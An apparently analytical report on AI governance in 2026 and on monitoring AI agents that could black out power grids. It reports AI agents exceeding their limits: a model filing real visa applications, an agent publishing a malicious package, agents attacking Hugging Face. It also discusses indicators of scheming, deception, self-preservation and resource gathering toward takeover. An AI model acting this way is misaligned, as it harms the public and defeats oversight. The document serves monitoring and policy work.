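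The White House chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee at each company review the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

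The accord did lead to some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating several AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify, so this inquiry could have more force than the accord.

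Congress had more ambitious plans but hadn't agreed on them. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). By early December, proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law. Democrats had won both houses in November and would take control in January, though Trump still opposed anything that might hinder the industry.

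So far, titotal has been closer on public alarm, and Yudkowsky and Soares have been closer on how little governments would do. But neither prediction has been severely tested. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026) notes that the incidents disclosed by then had caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. A blackout lasting weeks could cause both, and politicians would find it much harder to leave the response to the companies.

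### A collapse too severe to learn from

A disaster can be too large as well as too small to be a useful warning, because a larger one is more likely to persuade a government to act but may leave it less able to act well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blackout of a few hours has a 10 per cent chance of persuading a government to act, and that the government would then have a 95 per cent chance of still being able to act well. The chance of a useful response is about 10 per cent. If the two figures are both 80 per cent for a week-long blackout, the chance is 64 per cent. If they are 99 and 30 per cent for a blackout that lasts for months, it is about 30 per cent.

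During a long regional collapse, officials would be busy with water, food and hospitals. AI companies elsewhere could keep developing more capable systems, leaving less time to regulate them once officials were free to do so. Officials might even give AI more control over the grid if they thought it could restore power faster. A worldwide collapse would stop the AI companies too, but it would do terrible harm, and the companies could start again before anyone had agreed on new rules.

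The COVID-19 pandemic is a discouraging precedent. Experts had warned that dangerous viruses could leak from laboratories, and researchers still dispute whether this one did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a leak should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more lethal or infectious. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and they suspect the issue had become more political and therefore harder to address.

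### Preparing the response

Governments usually find it easier to respond to a failure that has already happened than to act on a prediction, and *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a concrete incident helps for this reason. But in a crisis, officials tend to adopt policies that are already written, which may have been designed for a different kind of disaster.

Some of the bills written in 2026 have this problem. Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describe it, the government could ask a judge to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of causing more than $1 billion in losses or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. A grid failure could easily pass either threshold, but the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. If a grid operator had authorised an agent to switch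 power lines and it switched the wrong ones, lawyers could argue that none of these had happened.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require government reviews of powerful models before their release. The reviews would check for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help people make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An agent could pass these reviews and still black out a region by mistake. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, also wants more resources for the federal agency that helps protect water systems and electric grids, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Those resources could be more useful than the reviews in an erratic collapse, provided some went towards recovery.

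*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that includes a duty of care for AI companies. This duty could fit an erratic failure better, because a company can breach it through carelessness, without any attack or escape. The draft would also override state AI laws, so its value would depend on whether the federal duty was stronger than the rules it replaced.

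Preparation also means deciding who will investigate. In November, members of both parties in the House of Representatives formed a group that plans to investigate why AI systems malfunction when they do, and to advise Congress on how to respond. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body that would draw on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. The group would be more useful if a law already required the AI company to hand over the agent's records. Congress could also decide in advance when other grid operators must suspend the same agent, because it would be easier to settle this fairly before anyone knew whose agent had failed.

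People can plan for a warning without counting on one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* condemns hoping that a disaster will win support for AI safety, since the purpose of the work is to prevent disasters. People waiting for a warning may also be tempted to exaggerate a weak one. If campaigners called a blackout a rebellion by an AI agent, and investigators then found that the agent had been trying to reduce a power bill, fewer people would believe the campaigners next time. The campaigners would have a sound case for limiting AI's access to the grid without claiming a rebellion.

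## What to monitor

Limiting what AI agents do to a grid requires knowing which agents have access to it. A list of those agents would help prevent erratic failures but would reveal little about a strategic AI that is waiting to act, which could use the same access faultlessly for years. An erratic agent leaves traces such as rejected commands and brief outages in the systems it operates. The main signs of a waiting strategic AI would be the power, machines and chips it acquires, because it needs them before it can do without people.

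### Traces of an erratic system

Regulators could start with a register of agents that can change something in a power, water or telephone network, or in a cloud company's control systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many for finance and business. The register would have to record which equipment each agent can control and whether a person has to approve its actions, because a simple count would treat an agent that drafts a water company's emails the same as one that sets the chlorine dose.

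Operators could also record near misses. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had found the real form online when the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. An agent meant to practise on a simulated grid could likewise find and act on a real substation if the simulation failed to load.

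Near misses are much more common than disasters, so operators can use them to estimate the risk of a disaster before one happens. Suppose protective equipment blocks 199 of every 200 dangerous commands that agents send. If operators count 40 blocked commands in a year, they can expect about 0.2 to get through, or one every five years. But this estimate covers only the kinds of mistake that the equipment is designed to detect. When Virginia's data centres disconnected from the grid together, their controls were working as designed, so nothing blocked them.

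Attempts that an agent abandons also belong in the record. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and given up. Those attempts did no harm, but OpenAI could have learned from them that a more persistent model might get through.

Regulators could estimate how far one mistake could spread by adding up the power that agents built on the same model can switch at once. Grid operators normally keep enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of their largest power station. If the reserve is 1,500 megawatts and ten utilities each let the same model switch 400 megawatts, a shared mistake could affect 4,000 megawatts. The utilities might not realise they use the same model if they bought their products from different suppliers.

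Drills can show how long staff would take to restore service by hand. Suppose a town's tanks hold enough water for 24 hours, and staff need 30 hours to switch the pumps to manual operation. If the agent failed, the town would have no water for six hours, even with all its equipment intact. The switch could come to take 50 hours without anyone noticing, as experienced staff retire and the agent does the work their replacements would have learned from.

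### Steps towards doing without people

Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over soon would try to become more self-sufficient, so people could watch for steps in that direction even if the AI wasn't causing incidents. It would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build new data centres and power sources.

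Much of the evidence would come from ordinary industrial statistics, such as the number of workers that power companies, robot makers and chip plants still need. An average across industries would be misleading. If machines could do 99 per cent of the work in power repair, 95 per cent in robot maintenance and 10 per cent in chip production, the average would be 68 per cent, but AI still couldn't replace its chips without people. The most urgent figure is the number of data centres that can run without the public grid, since an AI that can rely on them has less reason to spare the grid.

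These statistics can show how much reason a strategic AI would still have to wait, but not whether one exists. Companies automate work to save money, and may build their own power stations because they don't want to wait for a grid connection. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, people still do a few tasks, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. She warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before taking precautions.

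Evidence about a particular AI would have to come from unexplained resources, such as rented servers with no known user or robots that no department ordered. Even these could have an innocent or narrow explanation. To publish its malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account, which required a phone number. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that it tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider. It sought the account only to finish its task. A ten-year supply of spare chips would be far more worrying, so investigators should ask whether an agent would still have a use for what it acquired after its task ended.

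Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose one agent in a thousand is secretly gathering resources, and a check flags 80 per cent of those agents and 2 per cent of the rest. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged agents would be secretly gathering resources. If a second check were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, that share would rise to about 62 per cent among agents flagged by both. But the mistakes might not be independent, because a company expanding in a hurry could have both unexplained servers and unexplained payments.

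| Signal | What it detects | Who could collect it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents able to act on grids, water, telecoms or cloud controls | Exposure to erratic failure | Utilities, cloud companies and regulators | Access that an agent has but never uses |
| Blocked, reversed or abandoned commands | Erratic behaviour before it does harm | Operators and equipment makers | Drills and oversensitive equipment |
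| Capacity that one model can switch at once | How far a shared mistake could spread | National regulators | Agents with separate limits that would stop the mistake |
| Time to restore service by hand | How long a failure of either kind could last | Utilities, through drills | An unusually difficult drill |
| Data centres able to run without the public grid | A weaker reason for a strategic AI to spare the grid | Grid operators and planning authorities | Companies avoiding high prices or slow connections |
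| Human work left in power, repair, robot and chip production | AI's remaining need for people | Statistical agencies and manufacturers | Ordinary commercial automation |
| Chips, money, accounts or robots that nobody can explain | An AI gathering resources for itself | Cloud companies, banks and suppliers | Poor records, human fraud or an agent finishing a narrow task |

### A scale for loss of control

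The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a broader set of warning signs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of coming threats. By loss of control, they mean that an AI has gone so far outside its authorised limits that its operator can't prevent, contain or reverse the results. They list seven indicators:

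- scheming
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training
- drift, or a gradual loss of alignment while the model is in use.

Scheming is the clearest sign of a strategic AI, but an erratic AI could easily show goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. None of the seven indicators covers a plain mistake, such as forgetting which line supplies a hospital.

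The scale runs from 0, where nobody has observed any of the indicators, through five warning levels. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. The criteria for Level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and large-scale harm is occurring, or an AI has pursued misaligned objectives with cascading effects on connected systems or critical infrastructure.

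An erratic agent might cause a few Level 2 incidents, or none, before a collapse. The collapse itself would be hard to rate. It could count as Level 5 if the agent had pursued a badly chosen goal. The same damage could get a lower rating if the agent had simply made an error and operators could switch it off at once, because their controls would still be working and there might be no misaligned objective. A patient AI would cause no incidents while it behaved well, but the rating could jump straight to Level 4 if someone then discovered that it had been hiding its aims for years.

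The line between Levels 3 and 4 is the point where people can no longer make the AI safe without destructive measures. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the difference is whether the situation can be reversed. With an erratic agent, people might regain control of the AI in seconds but need months to repair the grid. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes account of how severe and persistent the harm is, which suits a blackout better. Its mildest category, deviation, covers harm below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.

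The *Q&A* also expects a gradual loss of control rather than an overnight "dramatic electrical grid blackout". That may be right for an AI that slowly gains influence, but a mistake shared by many copies of an agent could still cause a sudden blackout.

IST's ratings also depend heavily on judgement. In August 2026, it placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, although it found three indicators in AISI's most serious case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition. Three indicators in one case is a criterion for Level 4, but it's unclear from the scale whether meeting one criterion is enough. IST also thought the agents were focused on their tasks and had no broader goal. This assessment is much better evidence of an erratic cause than the level, which measures how serious an incident is and gives little indication of why it happened.

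### What companies have to report

Governments will miss many of these signals if they rely on the incidents that companies must report. The EU's AI Act covers infrastructure most directly, since its definition of a serious incident includes "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Once the reporting duty takes effect, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report such a disruption within two days of learning of it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents.

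The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of what qualifies, such as damage that requires rebuilding or the loss of a substation that would take years to replace. A week-long blackout that crews fully repaired might not qualify, though it could still be reportable if it killed someone or seriously damaged property. Under the draft, a provider that doesn't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible should still file an initial report, but near misses aren't reportable.

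The draft covers only high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in electricity or water supply but probably not an agent that schedules a data centre's computing. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The Act would also help investigators tell an erratic cause from a strategic one, because a provider must inform the authorities before altering the AI in a way that could affect the investigation. The European Commission counts changing log files as such an alteration.

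California's SB 53 has no category for infrastructure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, 15 days to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
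- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to undermine its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk must exceed roughly the same casualty or damage thresholds as in Anthropic's draft bill. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. An agent that broke into a grid's controls could meet these conditions, but an authorised one that switched the wrong lines might again fall outside them. Only the deception category could cover a patient AI before it hurt anyone, and someone would first have to detect the deception.

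GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify the EU. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If he is right, mandatory reports give a very incomplete picture.

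OpenAI wants California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but not an authorised agent opening the wrong circuit breaker.

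New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definitions as California's law, so it has the same gaps, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

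Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. California's emergency office will start producing summary reports in 2027, and New York will produce anonymised ones from 2028. A utility might therefore wait a long time to learn that another utility's agent had nearly caused a blackout, and even then might not learn which model was responsible.

Both state laws also focus on companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting to cover open models and ordinary agents as well. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. A utility using a small open model could cause a blackout that neither law requires anyone to report.

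Federal rules are mostly voluntary. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners had already issued joint principles in December 2025 for industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, valves and breakers. The principles advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure an AI can fail without stopping the service. This advice suits erratic failures well, but it doesn't provide a national count of agents or near misses.

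### Which failure deserves priority

The case for putting erratic failures first is that they already happen on a small scale and people can measure them. A utility that limits its agents' access can check whether dangerous commands become rarer, and it would have good reason to do so even if no AI ever plotted against anyone.

Patient, strategic systems are worth monitoring because a successful attack by one could do far more harm than an erratic collapse. Suppose an erratic collapse is ten times as likely as a strategic attack, but a strategic attack would do a thousand times as much harm. Halving the chance of an erratic collapse would then prevent the same expected harm as cutting the chance of a strategic attack by half a per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody could tell whether a monitoring programme had achieved such a small reduction. Still, governments can't assume that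 the easiest risk to measure is the most important.

Monitoring only for accidents would also favour systems that don't have any. If a regulator gave agents more access after each year without an incident, a strategic AI that waited to act would gain access faster than an erratic one. A year without incidents is only weak evidence that a system has good aims, so the regulator should base access on what the job requires, not grant it as a reward.

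Most day-to-day monitoring should probably focus on erratic failures, because operators can act on what they find. Governments could have a separate team trace unexplained resources and measure AI's dependence on people. The team would need a protected budget, since it might work well for years and find nothing. Judging it by the number of alarms it raised would encourage it to report ordinary automation as a strategic threat.

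### Measures that help with both

Some precautions, such as a limit on how many breakers an agent can open, don't require knowing whether an erratic or a strategic system will cause the failure. Tam, in *United States*, advises companies to consider restricting AI systems' permissions and making sure the companies can suspend autonomous functions. A limit on breakers would have to apply to all copies of an agent together, because a thousand copies that each opened one breaker could still black out a region.

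Manual operation kept most of the water utilities running after the July attacks. It also lets staff switch off an AI they no longer trust without causing an outage. An AI that operators can't do without has more power over them, even if it has never threatened them. But manual operation wouldn't replace a destroyed transformer, so utilities would also need spare equipment.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* argues that comprehensive emergency plans could reduce the harm from AI failures that disrupt essential services. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California's recommendations for AI legislation include ways for the state to respond to emergencies. An emergency plan for a power grid should include phones that work without mains power and a paper copy of the restart instructions.

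Utilities would have to keep paying people to practise work that an agent does more cheaply, and a company trying to save money might cut the drills first. Regulators could set a maximum time for restoring service without AI and test without warning whether utilities can meet it.
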